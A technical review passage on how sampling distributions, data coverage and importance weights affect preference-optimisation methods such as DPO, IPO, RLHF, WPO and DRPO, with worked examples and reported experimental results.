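The discussion so far has assumed unlimited data and training that reaches the exact minimum. Without these conditions, the sampling distribution matters even for preferences that fit scores perfectly, because it determines how precisely the data measure each gap. If raters prefer one response to another 60 per cent of the time, IPO's target gap at τ = 0.1 is 1. The average target has a standard error of about 0.5 with 100 labels for that pair, but 2.4 with four labels, more than twice the gap.

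The choice of pairs also affects how fast training approaches the minimum. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compares two ways of choosing the pair for each update, assuming the best possible step size. With N possible responses, a random pair multiplies the squared error by 1 − 1/N on average, while the pair with the largest error in its gap multiplies it by at most 1 − 2/N. For 100 responses, a tenfold reduction takes about 229 random pairs or at most 114 chosen ones. Finding the pair with the largest error requires knowing the true gaps, so in practice a developer would need a good reward model.

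*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simulation with a 32-parameter linear model and labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Best-of-8 sampling moved the parameters towards their true values faster than standard sampling and gave a smaller final error. Because the labels fitted DPO's assumptions, selecting better responses could save training steps without changing the target.

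Trained language models can be far from the ideal solution. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* estimates how often a perfectly trained policy would give the preferred response in a pair the higher probability, and compares this with published models. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, a set of comparisons with several raters per pair, Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 42 per cent of pairs, compared with about 99 per cent for the ideal policy. Across four models, the shortfall ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. Part of it may come from the difference between these pairs and the models' own training data, rather than from unfinished training. Still, a proof that q has no effect at the exact minimum is weak evidence about its effect on a policy this far from it.

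### Policies that cannot fit every response

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set each log-ratio separately. Even if suitable scores exist, the policy may be unable to represent them. The model is then misspecified, and some errors remain at the minimum of the loss. Training weights these errors by how often each pair occurs, as it does when the preferences are inconsistent.

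Gopalan and colleagues prove this for DPO. Among the rewards the policy can represent, DPO picks the one whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. In their example, three responses have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, where θ is its only parameter. The policy starts uniform, so its initial average score is 2. The table gives the results of DPO with τ = 1 and unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

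| Nearly all comparisons are between | Policy after training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First and third | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 |
| First and second | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 |

Training on the first dataset makes the policy worse than it was at the start. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average score.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, that does not change the pairs. It gives every response in the data an extra number, adjusted during training, which can absorb errors that the policy cannot. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would leave the RLHF solution the same, at least for small moves from the reference policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO, 31.7 after IPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. The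 gain is large, but a knowledge test only indirectly measures how well a method learns preferences.

Better sampling does not always solve the problem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF, offline DPO and online DPO when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited to represent the ideal solution. One of the online samplers, PILAF, was designed to make DPO's updates resemble those of RLHF. Some of its pairs are two responses drawn from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(1+τ) × π_ref^(−τ), which is further from the reference policy than the current policy is, and the other comes from a distribution proportional to π^(1−τ) × π_ref^τ, which is closer to it.

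Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the policy is too limited but the reward model is not. In that case, DPO with PILAF does no better than offline DPO, and both do worse than RLHF. If the reward model and the policy have the same limitations, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and in some cases online DPO beats both. These are existence proofs, so they do not show how common either outcome is.

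They also ran small experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the true one. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF with the true reward beat online DPO. Online DPO did better when they limited only the reward model. Both results match the theory, although neither experiment isolates the effect of the sampler.

### Responses missing from the data

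Coverage describes how well the sampling distribution represents the responses that a trained policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse it for the case where μ is the reference policy. Their global coverage condition requires a number C such that

π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C for every response y and every policy π that training could return.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO have no performance guarantee if this condition fails. Their DPO counterexample resembles the earlier one for IPO, except that even the reference policy never produces y₃. If the fitted rewards of y₁ and y₂ are each 0.01 too low and τ = 0.1, the policy gives y₁ and y₂ e^−0.1, or about 90 per cent, of their optimal probabilities. The other 10 per cent goes to y₃. The KL divergence is then infinite because π_ref(y₃) is zero, but the DPO loss does not reflect this.

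When global coverage does hold, they prove that DPO falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied reward on responses from the reference policy. RLHF needs less coverage because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/τ, so the bound on the probability ratio has to hold only for policies within that divergence. This bound can still be very large, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response far more likely.

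Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails in their three-response example even though the example has global coverage, with C = 3. This does not contradict the guarantee, which is useful only if ε is small. Good coverage prevents small errors on the data from becoming large errors elsewhere, but in this example the policy cannot represent the true reward, so ε stays large however much data there is.

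For language models, C is usually finite but enormous, so the practical concern is again how the network generalises to responses outside the training data. Pan and colleagues state that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, this is true of the response's logit, but its probability can still change because the probabilities must sum to one. In a neural network, the logit changes too.

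Song and colleagues tested both situations in simulations. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the data compared only the first 50. The data omitted the best response, yet DPO made it more likely while making the preferred responses in the data less likely. The shared features let the policy apply what it learned from the observed responses to the unseen ones. In the second simulation, each of 500 responses had its own parameter, and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about their quality. Whether missing responses do harm therefore depends on how well the network generalises, which cannot be determined from q alone.

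Song and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on a summarisation task, using GPT-4 to judge win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
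| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO achieved higher win rates while staying closer to the reference policy. Its penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards responses outside the data, but the preference term still uses the original pairs, so each response in the ordered and cyclic examples is still compared with the same alternatives.

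Collecting new comparisons can improve coverage itself. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the features of responses vary under the sampling distribution with how much they vary under the optimal policy. Their constant, also written C, is large when the data barely vary in some respect that matters to the optimal policy. They show that, in the worst case, an offline learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to reach an error of ε. If another model wrote the responses, C is the constant for that model's distribution.

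In the same analysis, on-policy DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C × log(1/ε). Each batch moves the policy closer to the optimum, which makes the next batch more informative. At ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C is 4.6, compared with 10,000 without on-policy sampling, ignoring constants that may differ between the two cases. The result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the policy can represent the optimum and that each batch is large enough. Under the first two assumptions, the sampling distribution does not change the solution, so on-policy sampling only reduces the number of comparisons needed.

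As an alternative to sampling from the current policy, Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that selects pairs according to how much their features reveal about the unknown parameters. This sampler removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds of training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees without a coverage condition for online methods based on both DPO and IPO. These methods add a bonus to the training objective that encourages the policy to try responses about which the data contain little information, and then collect preferences on those responses.

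## How do importance weights correct an offline loss?

Importance weights let comparisons between responses from μ stand in for comparisons between responses from another distribution, the target ν. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, the corrected loss is

the average over pairs from μ of [ν(y)ν(y′) / (μ(y)μ(y′))] × the loss on (y, y′).

A pair that ν would produce ten times as often as μ gets a weight of ten. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the label needs no weight of its own, because the probability of a rater's choice between two given responses is the same under both distributions and cancels in the ratio.

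If ν is the policy, the weight depends on the parameters being trained. The policy could then reduce the loss by making the responses in a high-loss pair less likely, without ranking them any better. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives this as the reason for stopping gradients through such weights, that is, treating them as constants in each update. In the first DPO example, the loss is 0.554 and τ is 0.1. With a weight of 1, the preference signal pushes y_w up and y_l down with a strength of 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043. Gradients through the weight would add a downward push of 0.554 on both responses, 13 times as strong. Much of this push would cancel in an exact average over the policy's responses, but it may not in a small batch.

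### The choice of target

| Target ν | Weight of each response | IPO's opponent | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling distribution, μ | 1 | μ | Never |
| Reference policy, π_ref | π_ref(y)/μ(y) | Reference policy | Never |
| Last round's policy, π_last | π_last(y)/μ(y) | Last round's policy | Once per round |
| Current policy, π | π(y)/μ(y) | The policy itself | Every update |

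The third column follows from the IPO derivation. A weighted average over pairs from μ equals an ordinary average over pairs from ν, so the proof holds with ν in place of μ. With a fixed target, the policy that minimises the corrected loss is

π_ref(y) × exp(p(y≻ν)/τ) / Z.

In the earlier ordered example, c supplied 80 per cent of the responses, which reduced the gap between a and b to 0.8. Weighting to a uniform target multiplies each comparison of a with b by 11.1 and each comparison of either with c by 1.4. This restores the gap of 2.67 that IPO learns from uniform sampling. But it also changes the opponent from μ to the uniform distribution, which is a mistake if the developer wanted to beat μ.

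Weighting the offline samples to match the current policy gives the online IPO loss in expectation, without sampling new responses. In the cyclic example, ordinary IPO puts 94 per cent of the probability on c because μ over-samples a. Under the corrected loss, a uniform policy is compared with a uniform opponent, so every win rate is 1/2 and every target gap is zero. The corrected loss leaves only the uniform policy unchanged.

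### The effect on DPO

DPO's ideal optimum does not move if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write it as

π(y)/π(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × [p(y≻y′)/p(y′≻y)]^(1/τ).

If raters prefer y three times out of four and τ = 0.5, the ratio of the two probabilities becomes nine times its value under the reference policy. The formula does not contain μ, so positive weights cannot change the solution as long as the policy can represent it.

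Weights do matter when the policy is too limited, as in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, where nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The next table shows what DPO learns with τ = 1 under different targets, assuming unlimited data that include some of the rarer comparisons.

| Training objective | Average true score of the policy's responses |
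|---|---|
| DPO, no weights | 1.85 |
| DPO weighted to a uniform target | 2.17 |
| DPO weighted to the current policy | 2.36 |
| RLHF with the true scores | 2.42 |

The untrained policy scores 2.00, so training lowers the score without the weights and raises it with them. Weighting to the current policy recovers most of the benefit of RLHF because it concentrates the policy's limited capacity on responses that the policy produces.

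### Why a single label ties the opponent to the weights

In the DPO example, the weights change only which errors count most. In IPO, they also change the distribution each response is compared against. Each label compares a response with the other response in its pair, so a response's average label is its win rate against the distribution that the weighted pairs represent.

A developer who could estimate win rates directly could separate the two effects by minimising

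the average over pairs from q of [gap − (p(y≻ν) − p(y′≻ν))/τ]².

Here ν is the opponent, and q determines only how much each error counts. The targets are differences between scores, so a sufficiently flexible policy can meet all of them whatever q is. In the cyclic example with a uniform opponent, the policy therefore stays uniform even if the data over-sample a. If the policy is too limited to meet every target, the developer can use weights to focus the loss on the policy's own responses without changing the opponent.

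The drawback is that someone has to estimate the win rate p(y≻ν), which a dataset with one label per pair does not supply directly. Estimating it requires either several comparisons for each response or a preference model, which predicts the outcome of comparisons that raters have not made.

### How quickly the weights become useless

The examples so far use exact averages over a few responses. With real responses, a handful of pairs can dominate the weighted loss. The effective sample size measures this:

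(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the first section's example, eight draws had an importance weight of 0.5 and two had a weight of 3. The effective sample size is 10²/20 = 5, so the ten weighted draws are about as informative as five equally weighted ones.

The weight of a response is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Suppose that log(ν/μ) for each token has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10 per cent. If the tokens are independent, the log-weight of a 300-token response has a variance of 300 × 0.1² = 3. For a normally distributed log-weight with variance s², the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−s²) of the data. This fraction is e^−3, or 5 per cent, for one response, and e^−6, or 0.25 per cent, for a pair, because a pair has twice the variance.

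| Standard deviation per token | Tokens per response | Effective share, one response | Effective share, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 0.0006% | 4 in 100 billion |

In the second row, a dataset of 63,000 pairs, about the size of the UltraFeedback training set, would be equivalent to about 156 pairs. That number would be even smaller if neighbouring tokens tend to deviate in the same direction.

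An effective sample size calculated from the data can also be too high. In the second row, half of all pairs have a weight below 0.05, but the average squared weight depends mostly on pairs with weights of around 8,000 or more, which occur about once in two million pairs. A dataset of 63,000 pairs will probably contain none of them, so its weights will look more even than those of the full distribution.

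Ackermann and colleagues prove a related result for a reward model trained on weighted comparisons. Their bound on its excess loss is proportional to the largest possible weight, and the part due to chance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Offsetting a tenfold increase in the maximum weight therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons.

### Ways to reduce the variance

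Self-normalisation divides each weight by the average weight in the batch. One very large weight then cannot inflate the whole update, although it can still dominate the other pairs. Self-normalisation also introduces bias, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes estimators that use it despite this bias because it lowers variance. The bias can be severe in small batches but shrinks as the batch grows. In a batch of one pair, the normalised weight is always 1, so there is no correction.

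Clipping caps each weight at a maximum value. In the 300-token example, a cap of 10 raises the effective share of pairs from 0.25 per cent to about 10 per cent. But it also removes 46 per cent of the total weight, all of it from pairs that are more than ten times as likely under ν as under μ. These pairs make up 61 per cent of pairs sampled from ν, but only 28 per cent of the weighted data after clipping. Collecting more data does not remove this bias.

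The IPO proof still holds if each response's weight is clipped separately, because the weighted pairs still act as independent draws from one distribution between μ and ν. That distribution becomes the opponent in the proof. Clipping the product of the two weights breaks the independence, so the average label no longer equals a win rate against one opponent.

A third method, flattening, raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. This multiplies the variance of the log-weights by η². With η = 0.5, the effective share in the same example rises to 22 per cent. The target and IPO's opponent both become proportional to μ(y)^(1−η) × ν(y)^η. A fourth method divides ν by a mixture of μ and ν. If ν makes up a tenth of the mixture, no response's weight can exceed 10. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, includes mixture denominators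 among recent techniques for stabilising preference training.

Two other works use these methods in reinforcement learning. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) sets the clipping limit from the effective sample size of the token ratios in each batch, so the limit need not be tuned by hand. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines clipping with self-normalisation for whole responses. It notes that the exact analysis of its on-policy objective no longer applies with these approximations.

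The full product of token ratios can still be useful outside preference training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to weight examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given responses, and reports strong performance.

### When μ is unknown

All these methods need the probability of each response under μ. Developers often cannot calculate it, because most providers of closed models do not let users score existing text. Even developers who can score the text also need to know the sampling settings. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, for example, makes likely tokens even more likely, so the model's ordinary probabilities are the wrong denominator for the importance weights.

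*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating μ by fine-tuning a model on the responses in the dataset. Errors in the estimate compound across tokens, as differences between models do. If the estimated probability of every token is 1 per cent too low, the weight of a 300-token response is too large by a factor of about 20. WPO avoids this problem by omitting the denominator, but Ackermann and colleagues point out that the correction is then exact only if μ gives every response the same probability.

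If a developer keeps only the best and worst of eight responses, the denominator of the importance weight has to be the probability of selecting that pair. Dividing by μ(y)μ(y′) corrects for the model that generated the responses but not for the selection.

### Weighting the choice within a pair

Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* introduces, applies importance sampling to a different distribution. It treats each pair as a situation with two possible actions, preferring the first response or preferring the second. The policy takes the first action with probability

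π(y) / (π(y) + π(y′)).

The dataset gives the outcome of both actions, because a win for one response is a loss for the other. MPO therefore assigns each action a sampling probability of 1/2. The importance weight is the policy's probability for the action divided by 1/2, so it lies between 0 and 2 however long the responses are. The preference part of the loss then reduces to the negative of the policy's probability for the recorded choice.

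This avoids the variance problem because it leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged. If μ over-samples one response, MPO's loss therefore gives that response too much weight. The bounded loss also makes MPO learn slowly from pairs that the policy orders badly, whereas DPO gives such pairs the most weight. In the first DPO example, the log-probabilities of −42 and −39 give the recorded choice a probability of 4.7 per cent. MPO's gradient is then proportional to 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.045, compared with 0.25 for two equally likely responses.

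MPO replaces the KL penalty with a term that keeps the policy likely to produce the examples used to train the reference policy. This method needs no new samples and no copy of the reference policy in memory, but it does need those examples, which developers often do not have for a model that someone else trained.

### Weighting the reward model's data

Ackermann and colleagues apply weights to RLHF, where the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the starting model. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, starts with ordinary RLHF. After 100,000 training samples, it weights each original pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. It then trains a new reward model on the weighted pairs, without new labels, and continues training the policy. From then on, the KL penalty measures distance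 from the latest policy instead of the starting model.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters, both to label the training pairs and to measure how often the trained policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset. The table gives these win rates after three stages of the corrected method.

| Task and model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Corrected reward model |
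|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia-1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia-2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia-6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia-1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller and judge, the method raised Pythia-1B's win rate in summarisation from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549, because weighting the pairs and retraining the reward model took 52 minutes each time.

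The method clearly improves on standard RLHF in these tests, but the weights may not be the main reason. In a separate single-run comparison, standard RLHF reached 59.6 per cent, and changing only the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 after two stages and 71.7 after three. The new reference accounts for about two-thirds of the three-stage gain.

The weights are also close to equal. Ackermann and colleagues raise each raw weight to the power η = 0.001, which turns a weight of one in a thousand into 0.993. This is much flatter than the geometric mean of the token ratios, although they describe the two as close for the chatbot responses. Those responses have 106 tokens, so a geometric mean needs an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. Win rates across values of η from 0.001 to 0.03 ranged from 70.0 to 74.4 per cent with no clear trend. They do not report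 a run with η = 0, which would retrain the reward model on equally weighted pairs and show how much the weights contribute.

### Weighting the DPO loss against over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy moves further from its reference but its responses stop improving or get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this in DPO, IPO and SLiC, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute part of the problem to the squared-gap penalty implicit in these losses, which resembles a KL penalty only while the policy stays close to π_ref.

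Their correction assumes that π_ref wrote the responses, and multiplies the loss on each pair by

[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

With these weights, the average loss equals that of online DPO, and the gradient of the squared-gap penalty is proportional to that of the KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues checked the second property on a problem with four possible responses. The angle between the unweighted penalty's gradient and the KL gradient grew as τ fell, and could exceed 90 degrees at low τ. The weighted penalty's gradient stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient.

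The paper also clips the product of the two ratios. The printed formula takes the larger of the product and a constant, which would impose a minimum, but the text describes a maximum. The best limit in the paper's tests was e¹, about 2.7, which is so low that the clipped loss differs substantially from the online DPO loss whenever the policy has moved far from the one that sampled the data.

The summarisation experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with a separate reward model as the true judge. At τ = 0.01, most of the other methods reached their highest win rate after 30 to 40 per cent of the training data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level, at a much lower KL divergence. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback,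 the weighted version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.3 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for DPO and 6.9 per cent for χPO, a method with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The UltraFeedback result does not test the exact correction, because models other than π_ref wrote the responses. When responses come from another distribution μ, weighting them by π(y)/π_ref(y) gives a target proportional to μ(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y), which equals the current policy π only if μ = π_ref.

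There is also reason to doubt that the summarisation results come from a good estimate of the online loss. Exact importance weights average 1 over the sampling distribution. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, which suggests that the policy had moved to responses that the dataset did not contain. The weights on the remaining pairs became small, so the updates did too. They describe this as implicit early stopping. It helps prevent over-optimisation, but it cannot teach the policy about the responses it now produces.

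### Combining weights with a preference model

Doubly robust estimators combine importance weights with a model that predicts outcomes, and remain accurate in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) brought the idea to language models. Xu and colleagues extended it to pairwise preferences with doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO).

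DRPO maximises the same objective as IPO, the policy's win rate against the sampling distribution minus a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues show that the win rate is

½ × the average of π(y_w)/μ(y_w) over the preferred responses.

If the policy equals μ, every ratio is 1 and the win rate is 1/2, as it should be. Only one response in each pair needs a weight, because the other is drawn from μ, which remains the opponent. In the 300-token example, this leaves an effective share of about 5 per cent, instead of 0.25 per cent if both responses were weighted.

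The full estimator begins with the win rate that a preference model, g, predicts for responses sampled from the current policy. It then adds the average of

½ × [π(y)/μ(y) − π(y′)/μ(y′)] × [I − g(y,y′)],

where I is the label. If the preference model is right, I − g averages zero for every pair, so errors in the weights do no harm. If the weights are right, this term cancels the preference model's errors. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors.

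Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews written by a 7-billion-parameter model, using a sentiment classifier as the rater. With 3,000 pairs, the typical error in the estimated win rate was about 2 percentage points when the preference model and the sampling distribution were both correct, 9 when only the preference model was correct, 13 when only the sampling distribution was correct, and 21 when both were wrong. The 13-point error barely changed between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, although in theory it should fall towards zero. This is probably because they clipped the weights at 100, which leaves a bias that more data cannot remove.

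During training, Xu and colleagues stopped gradients through the weights and kept them between 0.04 and 2.5. In a summarisation test with Pythia-1B, the judge preferred DRPO's summaries to IPO's 98.5 per cent of the time. A difference this large is probably due in part to IPO's settings, which they left at their software's defaults. On a dialogue dataset, DRPO performed about as well as DPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model, and better with a more general one. DRPO is not purely offline, because the policy must generate two or three new responses per prompt during training for the preference model to evaluate.

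## How do practical methods approximate the weights?

WPO avoids both unknown sampling probabilities and extreme weights by using only the current policy's token probabilities, averaged over each response.

### How WPO builds its weights

Zhou and colleagues derive WPO from an imagined procedure. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt drawn at random from the dataset, and the pair is kept only if the dataset contains a label for it. Repeating this indefinitely produces a new dataset in which each labelled pair appears with a frequency proportional to π(y_w) × π(y_l), the product of the policy's probabilities for the two responses. Training on the new dataset is equivalent to training on the old one with each pair's loss multiplied by that product. The procedure would discard almost every pair, but nobody has to run it because the policy's probabilities are easy to calculate.

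The raw product is a poor weight in practice. If tokens typically have a probability of 0.7, a 110-token response is about 35 times less likely than a 100-token one, so the weights mostly measure length. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

w(y) = exp[(log π(y₁) + … + log π(y_n)) / n],

where n is the number of tokens and π(y_t) is the probability of token t given the prompt and the tokens before it. The weight of a pair is w(y_w) × w(y_l).

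This version still penalises some of the policy's own responses. Where many continuations are reasonable, as in a poem, every token has a low probability, even if the policy wrote the text. Zhou and colleagues want all responses sampled from the policy to have a weight of 1, but found that their weights varied widely. They propose two adjustments, which they call alignment. Each divides a token's probability by a benchmark for its position before taking the geometric mean:

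- greedy alignment uses π(y_t) / (the highest probability of any token at that position)
- sampled alignment uses π(y_t) / (the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens at that position).

The sum of the squared token probabilities is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy, because token v is drawn with probability π(v) and contributes π(v) to the average.

The table applies these formulas to an invented response of four tokens.

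| Position | Probabilities of the possible tokens | Token in the response | Greedy ratio | Sum of squares | Sampled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The response has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0324, and the fourth root of this is the length-normalised weight, 0.42. The greedy ratios multiply to 0.30, whose fourth root gives a weight of 0.74. The sampled ratios multiply to 0.67, whose fourth root gives a weight of 0.90. WPO uses sampled alignment by default because it did best in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

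Even sampled alignment does not give the policy's own responses a weight of exactly 1. At the fourth position, the possible ratios are 1.33, 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, their average is 1, but their geometric mean is 0.93. Text that always uses the most likely token has a weight of at least 1, so formulaic responses count slightly more than typical samples.

### What the weights target without a denominator

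Ackermann and colleagues object to WPO's weight because it omits μ(y), the denominator of the exact weight π(y)/μ(y). The imagined procedure obscures this omission because it treats the dataset as a fixed list of pairs. But the pairs were sampled from μ, so those that μ favours appear more often, and the weighted loss still depends on μ.

The loss that WPO does minimise follows from writing out the average over pairs from μ:

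Σ μ(y)w(y) × μ(y′)w(y′) × the loss on (y, y′), summed over all pairs.

This is the ordinary loss, up to a constant, for pairs drawn from a distribution proportional to μ(y) × w(y). If the weights are fixed, the IPO proof applies to that distribution, so IPO trains the policy to beat it. With the raw weight w = π, this distribution is proportional to μ × π instead of π.

The difference is large in the earlier cyclic example, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and μ gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

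| Current policy: a, b, c | Opponent with exact weights | Opponent with w = π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.015, 0.015 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |

If the policy is uniform, the raw weights are all equal, so they correct nothing. If the policy equals μ, no correction is needed, but the weights concentrate the opponent even more on a.

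Alignment largely fixes the second of these cases, because it gives the policy's own responses weights close to 1, but it cannot fix the first. Two responses that are equally predictable under the policy get the same weight, even if μ produces one a hundred times as often as the other. Ackermann and colleagues make the same point about all of WPO's scaled versions.

Averaging over tokens also makes the correction much weaker. Suppose the policy makes one 300-token response e^30, or about 10 trillion, times as likely as another of the same length. Their length-normalised weights differ by a factor of only e^0.1, or 1.11. The opponent is therefore close to μ, tilted slightly towards text whose tokens are more likely on average under the policy. In the cyclic example, suppose b and c have weights of 0.9 and a has a weight of 0.6. The opponent's probability of choosing a then falls from 80 to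 73 per cent, and at τ = 0.1 IPO still puts 91 per cent of its probability on c, compared with 94 per cent without weights. For the opponent to be uniform, b and c would each need eight times the weight of a.

The small weights keep the variance low, which is why WPO is usable on ordinary datasets. If the logarithm of w has a standard deviation of 0.2 across responses, the effective sample size is still about 92 per cent of the pairs. But WPO achieves this stability by giving up most of the correction, so any benefit probably comes from emphasising certain pairs rather than from simulating on-policy training accurately.

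Ackermann and colleagues consider WPO a reasonable heuristic when μ is unknown. They also say it consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, but it had a higher win rate in only three of six comparisons.

### Weighting only one of the two responses

Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one response's weight. Using only the dispreferred response's weight, w(y_l), worked about as well as full WPO, while using only the preferred response's weight, w(y_w), usually did worse than DPO. They conclude that resembling the policy's own output matters more for the dispreferred response than for the preferred one.

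One-sided weights also change the preferences that the loss measures. The IPO proof requires a pair to have the same weight whichever response wins. The product w(y) × w(y′) meets this condition, but a one-sided weight depends on which response wins. Suppose raters are evenly split between y and y′, and the weights are w(y) = 0.9 and w(y′) = 0.6. If only the preferred response is weighted, each label in favour of y counts 0.9 and each label in favour of y′ counts 0.6, so the weighted preference for y is 60 per cent. For this pair alone, IPO's best gap at τ = 0.1 moves from 0 to 1. If only the dispreferred response is weighted, the weighted preference for y is 40 per cent and the best gap is −1.

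For DPO the effect has a simple form. Under the Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights, weighting the preferred response is equivalent to replacing its score r(y) with

r(y) + log w(y),

and weighting the dispreferred response replaces the score with r(y) − log w(y). The first rewards responses for being predictable to the current policy, which makes them more predictable still. The second penalises predictability and so counteracts this drift. The difference may help to explain why weighting the preferred response did so much worse, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

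One-sided weights cause a further problem for IPO. Its proof multiplies each response's log-ratio by that response's average label, which is no longer a win rate against any single opponent when the weights are one-sided. To keep IPO's interpretation, a developer should weight both responses or neither.

### Moving the weights inside the loss

WPO multiplies the loss on a pair, which changes how much the pair counts but not the gap that would fit its label best. Some methods multiply the log-ratio gap instead. For a weight c, the DPO loss becomes

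−log σ(c × τ × gap).

This is the same as giving the pair its own regularisation strength, c × τ. With c = 0.8, the first update on the pair is 20 per cent smaller than usual, but the gap that fits a given preference probability is 25 per cent larger. For IPO, the target gap would change from 1/(2τ) to 1/(2cτ). These weights therefore change what the policy learns even when the data fit the model perfectly, whereas exact importance weights do not change what DPO learns in that case.

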